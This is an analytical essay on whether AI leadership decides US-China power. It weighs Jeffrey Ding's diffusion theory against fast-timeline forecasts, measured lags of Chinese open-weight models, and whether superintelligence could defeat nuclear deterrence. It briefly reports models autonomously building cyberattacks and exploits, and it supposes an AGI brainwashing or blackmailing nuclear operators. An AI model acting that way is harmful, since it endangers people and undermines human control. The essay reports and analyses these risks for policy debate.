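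Electricity dates from the same period but paid off later. Engineers developed a practical dynamo in 1871 and a steam turbine generator in 1884. In 1899 electric motors supplied just under 5% of the horsepower in American factories. Their share reached 55% by 1919, but the full effect on manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s, about half a century after the dynamo. German factories electrified at a similar pace, from 20% of horsepower in 1907 to 76% in 1933, but stayed less productive than American ones because they used the new systems less efficiently. Measuring the spread of AI by counting its users could likewise miss differences in how efficiently they use it.

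Ding tells similar stories about the other two industrial revolutions. France made many of the early breakthroughs in the first, but Britain had more people who understood applied mechanics, some from night lectures at mechanics' institutes. They spread iron machinery through the whole economy. In the third, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and key semiconductor components in the 1980s, and Japan reached about 90% of American productivity before stalling in the 1990s. It had trained too few software engineers, and computers spread more slowly there than in the United States.

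Each of these outcomes has other possible causes. In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), David Kang argues that Japan was always too small to match the United States and that its governments failed to reform. Japan's economy grew by only 0.97% a year between 1990 and 2019. Ding agrees that fiscal and monetary policy contributed. He also tests the link between software skills and computerisation across a wider group of countries, which strengthens the third case but not the first two.

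Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can identify a general-purpose technology in advance, so Ding's theory explains the past better than it guides the present. Ding replies that patents offer an early sign. Machine-learning patents, for example, attract citations from a much wider range of technologies than biotechnology patents do. Drezner's objection matters less for AI than it might for other inventions, because hardly anyone in this dispute doubts that AI is general-purpose. The participants disagree about whether AI will spread as slowly as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

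### Electricity goes to war

Aschenbrenner's claim about the Gulf War falls outside the theory, which is about economic growth. In testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, Ding (2023) said his argument had "less bearing on other channels" through which AI could affect national security. A surprise weapon would be one such channel. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, had already tried to extend the theory to armed forces by studying how electricity had affected them.

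Electricity changed war through searchlights, telegraphs, radio and the aiming of naval guns, and through factories that could mass-produce aircraft. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year. Electricity did not produce the war-winning weapon that people at the time expected. An American magazine had predicted in 1911 that by 1950 waves of electricity would consume everything within hundreds of miles.

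Most of this took a long time. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet carried wireless sets in 1900 and had a patchy worldwide network by 1914, but Germany did not fully equip its air force with radio until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

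Armed forces also depended on civilian industry. Russia pioneered radio jamming in 1904, but it had no leading electrical companies and few trained technicians. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. German officers could read detailed Russian marching orders, and German forces took 100,000 prisoners.

Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from the early 2010s. If AI followed electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not arrive until the 2050s. They add in a footnote that technologies may be spreading faster than they used to, and they caution that one historical case proves little. The length of the delay also depends heavily on which military use one measures to. The British fleet got its first wireless sets 12 years after Hertz's experiments, while the German air force came 50 years after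 them. An early use could therefore decide a war decades before full adoption.

Their comparison case, the submarine, is harder to reconcile with the slow timetable. It was a narrower technology with few civilian uses, and adopting it did not require reorganising a whole navy. The US Navy introduced what historians generally count as the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial submarine fleet. Even Russia, which was far behind in radio, nearly kept up.

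Much therefore depends on whether a given military use of AI is more like electricity or the submarine. An army that wants AI to plan its supplies, schedule its repairs and sort its intelligence will have to retrain people and rebuild its databases, and Ding and Dafoe are probably right that this will be slow. But a single cyber unit could use a system that finds flaws in enemy software, and such a system could spread faster than submarines did because it doesn't need a shipyard. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that some military uses of AI will have few links to civilian industry, but they expect the broad improvements to matter more in the end.

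### China's diffusion deficit

*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) argues that writers on China's rise pay too much attention to its capacity to invent. Ding's shorter version of the argument, *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024), defines diffusion capacity as a state's ability to spread existing innovations through its economy. A country can score well on patents, research spending and star scientists while most of its firms don't adopt the innovations.

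The Soviet Union was such a country. It scored very well on doctorates and research spending and put the first satellite into orbit, but its planned economy never computerised on a large scale. Ding thinks China has a milder version of this problem. It has cloud computing giants such as Alibaba, yet its businesses have adopted cloud services at half the American rate. Beijing has tried to introduce an AI degree across its university system, much as Japan's education ministry tried to control the teaching of software engineering. American universities decide for themselves, and Ding believes this helps them adjust. He also finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian and military industry, although many in Washington assume the reverse.

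If Ding is right, an American lead in AI models is less important than it looks. Losing it would also matter less, because the United States would still be ahead in putting AI to use.

The cloud figure is good evidence about ordinary businesses, which are the ones that matter for Ding's theory. But it measures how they took up an earlier technology, and Chinese firms might take up AI faster. Kang points out that by Ding's own figures, rising productivity accounted for 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that China is bad at absorbing technology. China's success with electric cars suggests that it can spread a new product quickly when it has the factories. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology and accepts that spreading AI through society is part of winning. Wang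 warns that China might do better than America once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck, unless America builds more power plants and revives its manufacturing.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Ding's impatience with Anthropic's paper on 2028 comes from this research. In ChinAI, he lists seven assumptions in the paper that he considers unfounded. The two most important are that the next two years will decide the competition with China and that new AI abilities will reach armies and economies almost at once.

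Anthropic says there is "only a limited period of time to set the conditions of the competition". Ding, who has worked on AI governance since 2017, jokes that AGI is "always two years away from being two years away". Ding recalls that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would arrive in 2026 or 2027. Sixteen months later, the company gave the date as 2028.

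The joke is fair, since the forecasters' dates have slipped before, but what they predict could still happen later. Ding's second point would hold even if Anthropic had the date exactly right, because a brilliant model that few organisations know how to use would not yet have changed the balance of power.

Anthropic claims that a regime with a new capability in targeting or drone swarms can field it "in weeks, not years". It cites Ukraine, where developers have cut the cycle of designing and testing weapons to weeks. Ding answers that people have exaggerated how much AI the drones there contain, and that developers still have many problems to fix before such drones can operate on a large scale. He expects AI, like electricity, to have its main military effects in communications, transport and logistics.

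The evidence from Ukraine shows that an army at war can update a weapon quickly, but not that it could reorganise its command or supply system in weeks. Anthropic also mentions finding software flaws, and its claim is strongest there. Ding gives a different reply to that part of the claim, that AI may help defenders as much as attackers. He cites Mozilla's work with Anthropic's Mythos model, which was a warning but also showed that many of Mozilla's systems were fairly well protected. His argument is about who would benefit, and it doesn't rule out the benefit coming quickly.

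The assumed timetable affects policy. Chip controls slow China down now, but they also encourage it to build its own chip industry and supply chains beyond American reach. If the contest ends in 2028, those later effects matter little. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, China could have its own advanced chips before the most important part of the contest begins.

### If AI can do the adopting

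Every general-purpose technology that Ding has studied needed people to put it to use. People had to redesign factories around the dynamo and write the programs that firms needed for their computers. AI can already do some of this work. In the roundtable, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might be unique because its "own self-replication" could become the main driver of its spread. In his published response, Ding addresses other questions from the reviewers but not this one.

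The objection concerns the core of Ding's theory, which attributes slow adoption largely to a shortage of ordinary engineers. If a company could hire 1,000 artificial engineers by the hour, the shortage would ease, and it would ease fastest in countries with good access to the best models. Ding himself told The New Bazaar that using AI agents might turn out to be "more of just an effective communication exercise". If so, the broad base of trained engineers that gave America its past advantage would matter less.

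Faster adoption would also make an early start more valuable. Suppose, with invented figures, that one country gets a technology two years before its rival but takes 40 years to spread it, while the rival takes 25. The rival finishes in year 27, 13 years ahead. If AI made adoption ten times faster in both countries, the first country would finish in year 4 and the rival in year 4.5, even though the rival would still spread the technology 1.6 times as fast.

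A half-year lead in AI could widen before the rival closed it if the leading country's AI were improving itself and income from wide adoption were paying for more chips. None of Ding's three industrial revolutions tests whether a small lead can compound in this way. He says his book confirmed long delays across more than ten general-purpose technologies. That answers the complaint that three cases are few, but not the complaint that all of them lacked this kind of compounding.

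In 2024 Ding described the argument from recursive improvement as reasonable, but he expected deployment to be "a little messier" and to still need people to monitor AI systems and reorganise work around them. In 2026 he conceded that AI could differ from earlier technologies, especially if recursive self-improvement speeds up both development and diffusion. In response, he cites an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of its code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". Their main job changed from writing code to designing the AI agents' environment, setting the agents' incentives and building feedback loops to monitor them. Ding asks readers to imagine the same adjustments across a whole economy or army.

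The warning is sensible, but one small team is weak evidence for a delay of decades. The engineers did reorganise their work, and they spent Fridays cleaning up only for a time. Other teams can copy what they learned or ask an AI to set it up. One reader commented below the essay that Ding's book had shaped their view of AI, but that, apart from one sentence, Ding had dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement and had not taken seriously the prospect of massive gains on a short timeline.

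Ding's historical work offers a better defence of his position. Senior naval officers resisted radio because it threatened their authority, and more technicians would not have removed that objection. An AI can write a hospital's new scheduling software in an afternoon, but it cannot make the consultants accept the new schedule, settle who is liable for a mistake or build a new ward. So AI could remove the shortage of skills, the obstacle Ding stresses most, and leave in place the struggles over authority that he has studied less. Those struggles might take years to resolve, but nothing in the argument shows that they would take four decades, particularly in a country whose leaders were frightened of losing.

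### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Consumers have taken up AI far faster than factories took up electricity. Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. The phones, internet connections and payment systems they needed were already in place. Schneider makes a similar point about business, which now has national markets and venture capital to finance whatever succeeds. But opening an account is more like replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor than rebuilding the factory around electric power.

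The best evidence that AI can speed up its own adoption comes from coding. Within a few years, AI has come to write most of the code at the leading laboratories, which is core to their work. But these firms were the most likely to show such a change, because they employ more AI specialists than anyone else, their product is software, and a computer can check much of what the agents produce. Both accounts predict that such firms would go first, so the test is how soon an ordinary manufacturer or a county government follows.

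Productivity figures favour Ding's view so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, that output per hour had risen by 2.1% in a year, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the previous two years. Growth should have been well above that if AI had already transformed most workplaces. But the figures are a poor guide to the future. Robert Solow complained in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity boomed in the following decade. A much faster transformation could also begin without showing up in the data for its first year or two.

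The military evidence is the thinnest. Developers in Ukraine can revise a weapon in weeks, but neither Ding nor Anthropic points to an armed force that has rebuilt itself around AI. The accounts imply different developments over the next few years, so observers could test them against what happens.

| What to watch | Would favour slow diffusion | Would favour a lead that compounds |
|---|---|---|
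| Ordinary firms | They buy AI but need years and many trained staff to change how they work | They reorganise within months, with AI doing most of the technical work |
| Productivity | Growth stays near its usual range for years after AI can do most office work | Growth jumps soon after better models appear, first in the countries that have them |
| Ranking of countries | It follows skills and the reach of AI into ordinary firms | It follows early access to the best models |
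| Armed forces | New abilities stay in trials or a few special units | Many units use a new ability within weeks or months |

AI might change some fields much faster than others. It could give one government a dangerous advantage in hacking within months but take twenty years to change its hospitals, factories and army. The forecasters would then be right about the early danger and Ding about lasting economic leadership, and a government would need to prepare for both.

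## How long a lead lasts: DeepSeek and after

The first country to get a dangerous ability gains from it only until its rival catches up. Aschenbrenner thought a two-year lead would leave room for caution but a two-month one would not, and Anthropic hoped for a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the winter of 2024–25, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models that tested whether leads that long were realistic.

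### What each side had expected

Those who expected a long American lead thought the gap would widen because each generation of models needed far more chips than the last, and American export controls had barred Nvidia's best chips from China since 2022. Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, called for tighter controls a few weeks before DeepSeek's second release. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei quotes their view that Huawei's best chips were far less capable than Nvidia's and that China was struggling to meet its own needs. Aschenbrenner expected leaks to China unless the laboratories improved their security, so he could have explained either a wide gap or a narrow one.

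The scholars' view is easier to check. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) set out to calm fears that regulating AI would hand the lead to China. The worried people they quoted included Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who later helped write the MAIM proposal. Chinese researchers had told them that China's language models were at least two or three years behind. They found 17 Chinese models that used Nvidia chips and only three that used Chinese ones. Chinese developers also had to satisfy censors and relied on research published abroad. The essay concluded that China trailed by "years, not months".

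Days before DeepSeek's first release, The New Bazaar published an interview in which Ding said the essay showed that China was "still very much a fast follower". He said China's shortage of training data had since eased, and that no single country would have all the leading firms in a field as broad as AI.

The two camps therefore agreed more than their later arguments suggest. Both thought America was well ahead in 2023, but they disagreed about whether anyone could keep such a lead and how much it was worth.

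### Two models in two months

DeepSeek released V3, a pretrained model, in December 2024. Pretrained models learn mainly by predicting huge amounts of text. R1 followed in January 2025. It added a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and learns to reason at length before it replies. OpenAI had released its first model of this kind only in September 2024. Both DeepSeek models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run them.

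DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.58 million, which caused much of the excitement. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Bank of America called the figure misleading because it left out the cost of research, experiments, architectures, algorithms and data. Amodei accepted it as the price of one training run but objected to comparisons with the billions American companies spend in total. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling by a factor of about four each year, and that V3 was worse than the American models of a year earlier by a factor of roughly two. He multiplied the two and concluded that a model costing an eighth as much would have been normal progress.

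DeepSeek also reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and Amodei guessed that the major American laboratories had two or three times as many. Some were reportedly H100s, which the controls had banned from the start, so DeepSeek could only have obtained them by smuggling. The rest were H800s, which were legal to export until October 2023, and H20s, which were still legal. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls.

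Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models 7 to 10 months older, though still clearly worse at practical coding. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?*, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts the lag at 9.8 months. R1 came closer, appearing 130 days after the first closed model with the same score on another of the firm's indexes, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private.

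DeepSeek's V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, an American model from March 2024. If China had still been two or three years behind, V3 would have matched a model from 2022 or earlier. Toner and colleagues were right that China was following, but within eighteen months their estimate of the gap was badly out of date. Alexandr Wang's 2023 remark that America was in a "relatively precarious position" has proved more accurate.

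### Everyone claims the result

Amodei argued that DeepSeek made export controls more important. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and he thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion. He took DeepSeek's mixture of chips as a sign that the controls were working, because he thought the company would otherwise have bought only the best ones.

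This is a fair defence of the policy, because controls meant to deny China millions of chips have not failed if one company has 50,000. But a failure by DeepSeek would also have counted in the policy's favour, so DeepSeek's success was a weak test of it. Amodei also made two forecasts that could prove wrong. The first was that the "crossover point", at which several companies could make good reasoning models, would soon pass. He thought it existed only because reinforcement learning was so new that raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains. The second was that the gap in chips would grow greatly.

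Hendrycks and Schmidt called R1 a "dangerous inflection point" in TIME and recalled that America's nuclear monopoly had lasted only about four years. They also warned in the article that automated AI research could give the first country to achieve it an "expanding lead". R1 supports the comparison with the bomb much better than it supports the warning. Rivals who stay a few months apart have little reason to sabotage each other, so the threat of sabotage is needed only if a lead can suddenly become large. R1's release did not show whether this can happen.

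At the end of 2025, Dan Wang expected Chinese laboratories to follow closely even if an American laboratory achieved superintelligence. The Lowy Institute quotes his view that China was behind, "but not by years", and that its laboratories were sometimes a bit closer to the American ones and sometimes a bit further away. Unless the first superintelligence was immediately decisive, he thought, America might fail to keep it to itself, as it had failed with the atomic bomb.

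### The gap up to December 2026

Amodei's first forecast has held up badly. In November 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2025) found that another Chinese company, Moonshot, had overtaken DeepSeek, and that more Chinese firms were building models near the front of the field. A year later Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka calculates that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier.

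By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because on this measure it grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. The choice of starting date also matters. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot had offered the model through its own service since 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights. On another Artificial Analysis index, the model then ranked behind only one American model, Claude Opus 5.5.

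Other testers find longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates, and Barry explains the one for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also measured the lag in hacking, and CAISI (2026) has tested a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in five fields.

| Date | Measured by | Model and ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
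| December 2024 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V3, general | 9.8 months |
| January 2025 | Raschka | DeepSeek R1, general | 130 days |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January, general | 4 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
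| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general | 93 days |

Most of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. They are a fair guide to China's position because Chinese laboratories make the best open-weight models, but they leave out any closed Chinese models that are better.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, whereas CAISI puts it about 8 months behind. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI added tests with unpublished questions, which developers could not have trained on. V4 Pro scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, close to the 96% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on a private programming test it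 scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%.

CAISI combined the results by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty. On the resulting scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a given task, and GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about twelve. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 tests, with open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The private tests deserve more weight, so Raschka's three months is probably near the low end of the true gap.

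Hacking is a more complicated case, because American laboratories moved ahead abruptly and Chinese laboratories differ from one another. AISI says that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. In July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American evaluation, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Within weeks another Chinese company, Zhipu, presented GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5% on a different hacking test, ahead of two leading American models (Axios, 2026, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*). Barry's later comparison still puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

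### Models kept back and models copied

All these measurements use models that outsiders can test, and Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose an American company uses a model internally for six months before selling it, and a Chinese company matches it three months after it goes on sale. The measured lag is three months, but if the Chinese company released its own model at once, the real lag is nine. In August 2026 Axios reported that some American laboratories were slowing releases because of security risks while Chinese ones pressed ahead. That would shrink the measured gap even if Chinese research had not sped up.

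Distillation also makes it harder to judge what Chinese laboratories can do independently. Anthropic complains that they train on American models' answers, so a Chinese model's abilities might partly reflect access to American ones. Similar reports about DeepSeek appeared in January 2025, and Amodei took no position on them. Copying is unlikely to fully explain R1, because OpenAI's o1 showed users only its final answers. DeepSeek could not simply have collected o1's reasoning, although the answers alone would have been useful.

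If distillation explains much of the short lag, American companies could lengthen the lag by keeping their best models off the market. Mythos Preview offers a partial test, because Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks by itself. Zhipu could hardly have collected Mythos Preview's answers in bulk, which suggests it had considerable ability of its own. But GPT-5.5 had been on general sale since April, and Zhipu could have learned from its answers.

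### What the chips can and cannot buy

Amodei's second forecast looks much better. Colin Kahl writes in Foreign Affairs that American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10%. It may seem odd that China is only months behind with about a seventh of America's computing power.

Aschenbrenner's figures help explain it. He estimated that computing power and algorithms together were improving about tenfold a year. At that rate, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's computing power reaches each level one year later. The lag in years is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so a sevenfold disadvantage means a lag of about ten months. The lag stays the same as long as the ratio does, and a two-year lag would require a hundredfold advantage.

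This rough calculation assumes that both sides devote the same share of their chips to training and that new algorithms soon reach both. Still, it suggests that each account is partly right. A follower can stay a steady distance behind despite having far fewer chips, but controls that cut its supply further would lengthen the lag. If Chinese laboratories had only Huawei's chips, with the 2 to 4% of Nvidia's computing power that Anthropic cites, the calculation gives a lag of 17 to 20 months. Most of the measured lags are shorter than ten months, so Chinese laboratories may be getting help that the calculation leaves out, such as distillation, or using their chips better.

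The shortage of chips is easier to see in how many customers a company can serve. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other organisations run the model on their own chips. That helps Moonshot spread the model, but it would not help a laboratory that wanted to run a huge number of artificial researchers in secret.

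### If months are enough

Dan Wang allowed for an immediately decisive advantage, and supporters of a race can still argue that intelligence recursion would provide one, a possibility Amodei also raised. If research went ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and CAISI's figure of eight months would be worth nearly seven years. If research went only twice as fast, the same leads would be worth six months and sixteen months.

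Past lags could be a poor guide to a recursion, when AI systems do the research that improves AI. The leading laboratory would have good reason to stop selling its newest models and publishing its methods. If it did, its rivals could no longer learn from them. Chips would also matter more. A rival that stole the system on the first day but had a seventh of the computing power could run only about a seventh as many AI researchers.

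Even so, the leader would have to turn its research into a usable advantage before the rival's own recursive self-improvement took off. A few months is too short to build a new missile defence, though it might be long enough for a cyberattack. A country in second place could also do a lot of damage, and an American lead in hacking would not by itself protect American computers from a model several months behind. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could study security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users, and turn them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

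If AI is already speeding up research more at the leading laboratories than at their followers, the gap between them should be starting to widen. So far the evidence is mixed. AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking ability was six to ten months for most of 2025 and then fell to four to seven, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap rose from three months to four. But months are a poor unit for measuring the gap, because a three-month lead means a larger difference in capability when progress is faster.

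The gap in ability is a better measure to watch. In May 2026 Epoch AI put it at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the gap grew steadily as American laboratories handed more of their research to AI, that would support the idea that a lead compounds. The idea would look weaker if Chinese laboratories kept up with far fewer chips and matched even the models that American companies withheld. The most direct evidence would be dated scores for the models that laboratories use internally, because recursive self-improvement would begin with those.

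## Could superintelligence cancel nuclear deterrence?

A country could lead the world in AI by several years and still be unable to protect its cities from a rival's nuclear missiles. This is a problem for both the race and sabotage strategies. Aschenbrenner's race strategy ends with China accepting American terms, but China could refuse them as long as its missiles worked. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project because it threatens their survival. If the rival could never disarm them, the main threat to their survival would be an AI that nobody controlled.

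Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that while nuclear deterrence lasts, even very large gains from AI will not necessarily let one nuclear power dominate another. They described three ways a state could end deterrence. It could destroy a rival's whole arsenal in one attack, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the networks its rival's leaders would use to order a launch. Or it could build missile defences so good that the rival's threat to retaliate no longer deterred it.

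### Why nobody invades North Korea

James Fearon doubts that AGI would make any of these work reliably. His chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", starts from a point that Thomas Schelling made in 1966. A state could use nuclear weapons on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, and Schelling thought this changed politics more than the weapons' destructiveness, which people tend to emphasize.

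North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not helped it remove the Kim family from power or stop the weapons programme.

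Fearon concludes that even spectacular economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear power. He compares wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, in which size and strength matter most, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one. For example, Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

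Nuclear deterrence protects only what a country values enough to risk nuclear war over. Fearon accepts that AI could help an early adopter seize less vital territory, and that better targeting could help China in the opening stages of an attack on Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "subnuclear dominance" for a large advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact. Fearon disagrees with them mainly about whether AI could go further and give one state a strategic monopoly over its rivals.

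### What the attacker would have to get right

To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go as planned, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation against the real target. A national air traffic system is also very complex, but its operators can test it and learn from their mistakes, whereas a disarming strike happens only once. Fearon therefore doubts that even an AGI could give its owner a trustworthy estimate of the chance of success.

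Hacking the command network might prevent the enemy from ordering a launch for a while. But the enemy would still have its weapons when the network recovered, unless the attacker had destroyed them or overthrown the government in the meantime.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be harder still. The other side could add decoys, make its missiles' paths unpredictable, or deliver a weapon without using a missile. Russia appears to have begun developing alternatives partly because it was worried about American missile defences.

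He also suggests some limits that would apply to any intelligence. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, a superintelligence cannot know the choice until the order goes out. It also could not reliably predict whether two countries will be at war in a particular year, because too much depends on small events nobody can observe. If it designed a brilliant weapon, people would still have to build factories, train soldiers and settle thousands of disputes about how to use it.

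No advance in computing can predict a coin toss, so a submarine can hide where it will turn next by choosing at random. This does not help if the attacker can already see the submarine. The impossibility of testing an attack beforehand is a better argument that deterrence would survive, because it applies however good the attacker's sensors become.

### AGI Calvinball

Fearon complains that people who disagree with him can always invent another capability for AGI. He calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If someone says that an AGI could hack a country's nuclear command system, the country can respond by disconnecting the system from outside networks. But then someone can say that the AGI would brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system. Fearon admits he doesn't know what anyone could do about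 that, but he doubts nuclear weapons would then be among the country's five biggest problems.

He objects to the policy implications. If an AGI might do anything that physics allows, no preparation is enough, and the only rational course is to destroy all AGI work everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build one would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

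Fearon means this conclusion to discredit the premise. Yudkowsky accepts a similar conclusion and wants a worldwide halt backed by airstrikes. The objection therefore works better against Aschenbrenner, who expects an AI powerful enough to overcome a nuclear rival but also expects the American government to own it safely.

Fearon is specific about decoys, coin tosses and printed code tables, but he mostly assumes that a threatened state would have its countermeasures ready in time, which gives defenders some of the same freedom he objects to. Sealing off a network is also harder than it sounds, as Anthropic's misconfigured tests showed in 2026. Armed forces presumably take much more care with nuclear command systems, but they could make the same kind of mistake.

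### Problems too large to compute

RAND researcher Edward Geist replies to Calvinball without depending on anyone's imagination. His book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that computers, however powerful, cannot guarantee the knowledge that a splendid first strike needs. Lin's (2025) review, which has the same title, explains two reasons why.

One problem is that the information may be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false evidence. An analyst needs a theory of which reports to distrust, but any data supporting that theory could be unreliable too.

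The other comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Many pictures of a battlefield can fit the same sensor readings. More sensors rule out some false pictures, but the work of combining the readings can grow faster than anyone can add computing power. Suppose a navy detects 100 faint signals, each of which could be a submarine or a decoy, and the correct way to classify each one depends on the others. There are about 10³⁰ possible combinations. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to check them all.

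Good methods can often skip most of the combinations, but Geist claims that in the hardest cases no method would finish in time to be useful. Fearon reports that Geist thinks this may hold even for quantum computers. Geist and Alvin Moon took the idea further in a 2025 working paper, "What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do". According to Fearon, they look for limits in both computational complexity and the laws of physics.

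History also supports Geist's argument. Aschenbrenner uses the American victory in the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. After that war, American commanders expected that they would soon be able to see everything on a battlefield. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that by the first quarter of the 21st century, the military would be able to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. Mobile launchers are still hard to find, although that period has now passed.

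But Lin points out that the theory describes the worst case, which a commander may never face, and that an approximate answer often takes far less work to find than the best one. Finding the shortest route through hundreds of addresses is an intractable problem, for example, but delivery companies manage well enough with a slightly longer route. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, notes that this kind of complexity describes how the work grows as a problem becomes infinitely large, whereas a real arsenal has a fixed number of launchers.

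A first strike fails even if the attacker finds 95 launchers out of 100. The defender can also make its launchers harder to find. It knows its own forces better than the attacker does, so it can simulate attacks on itself to see which decoys work. In another review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz (2025) singles out Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would combine faked images, false signals and other tricks. Hendrycks and colleagues list the same kind of machine among the ways AI might upset the nuclear balance. Such a machine could both strengthen deterrence and destabilize it, since a trick that hides a submarine might also confuse a government about whether it was under attack.

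Complexity theory therefore shows that a superintelligence could not be sure of solving every tracking problem, but one might still be able to track a particular country's submarines.

### How small chances of failure add up

Destroying every target is hard even when each attempt is very likely to succeed. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 100 targets and has a 99% chance with each. If success or failure with one target doesn't affect the chances with the others, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

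| Chance with each target | All of 10 targets | All of 100 targets | All of 300 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets, one target survives on average. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so one surviving submarine could be enough to make victory meaningless.

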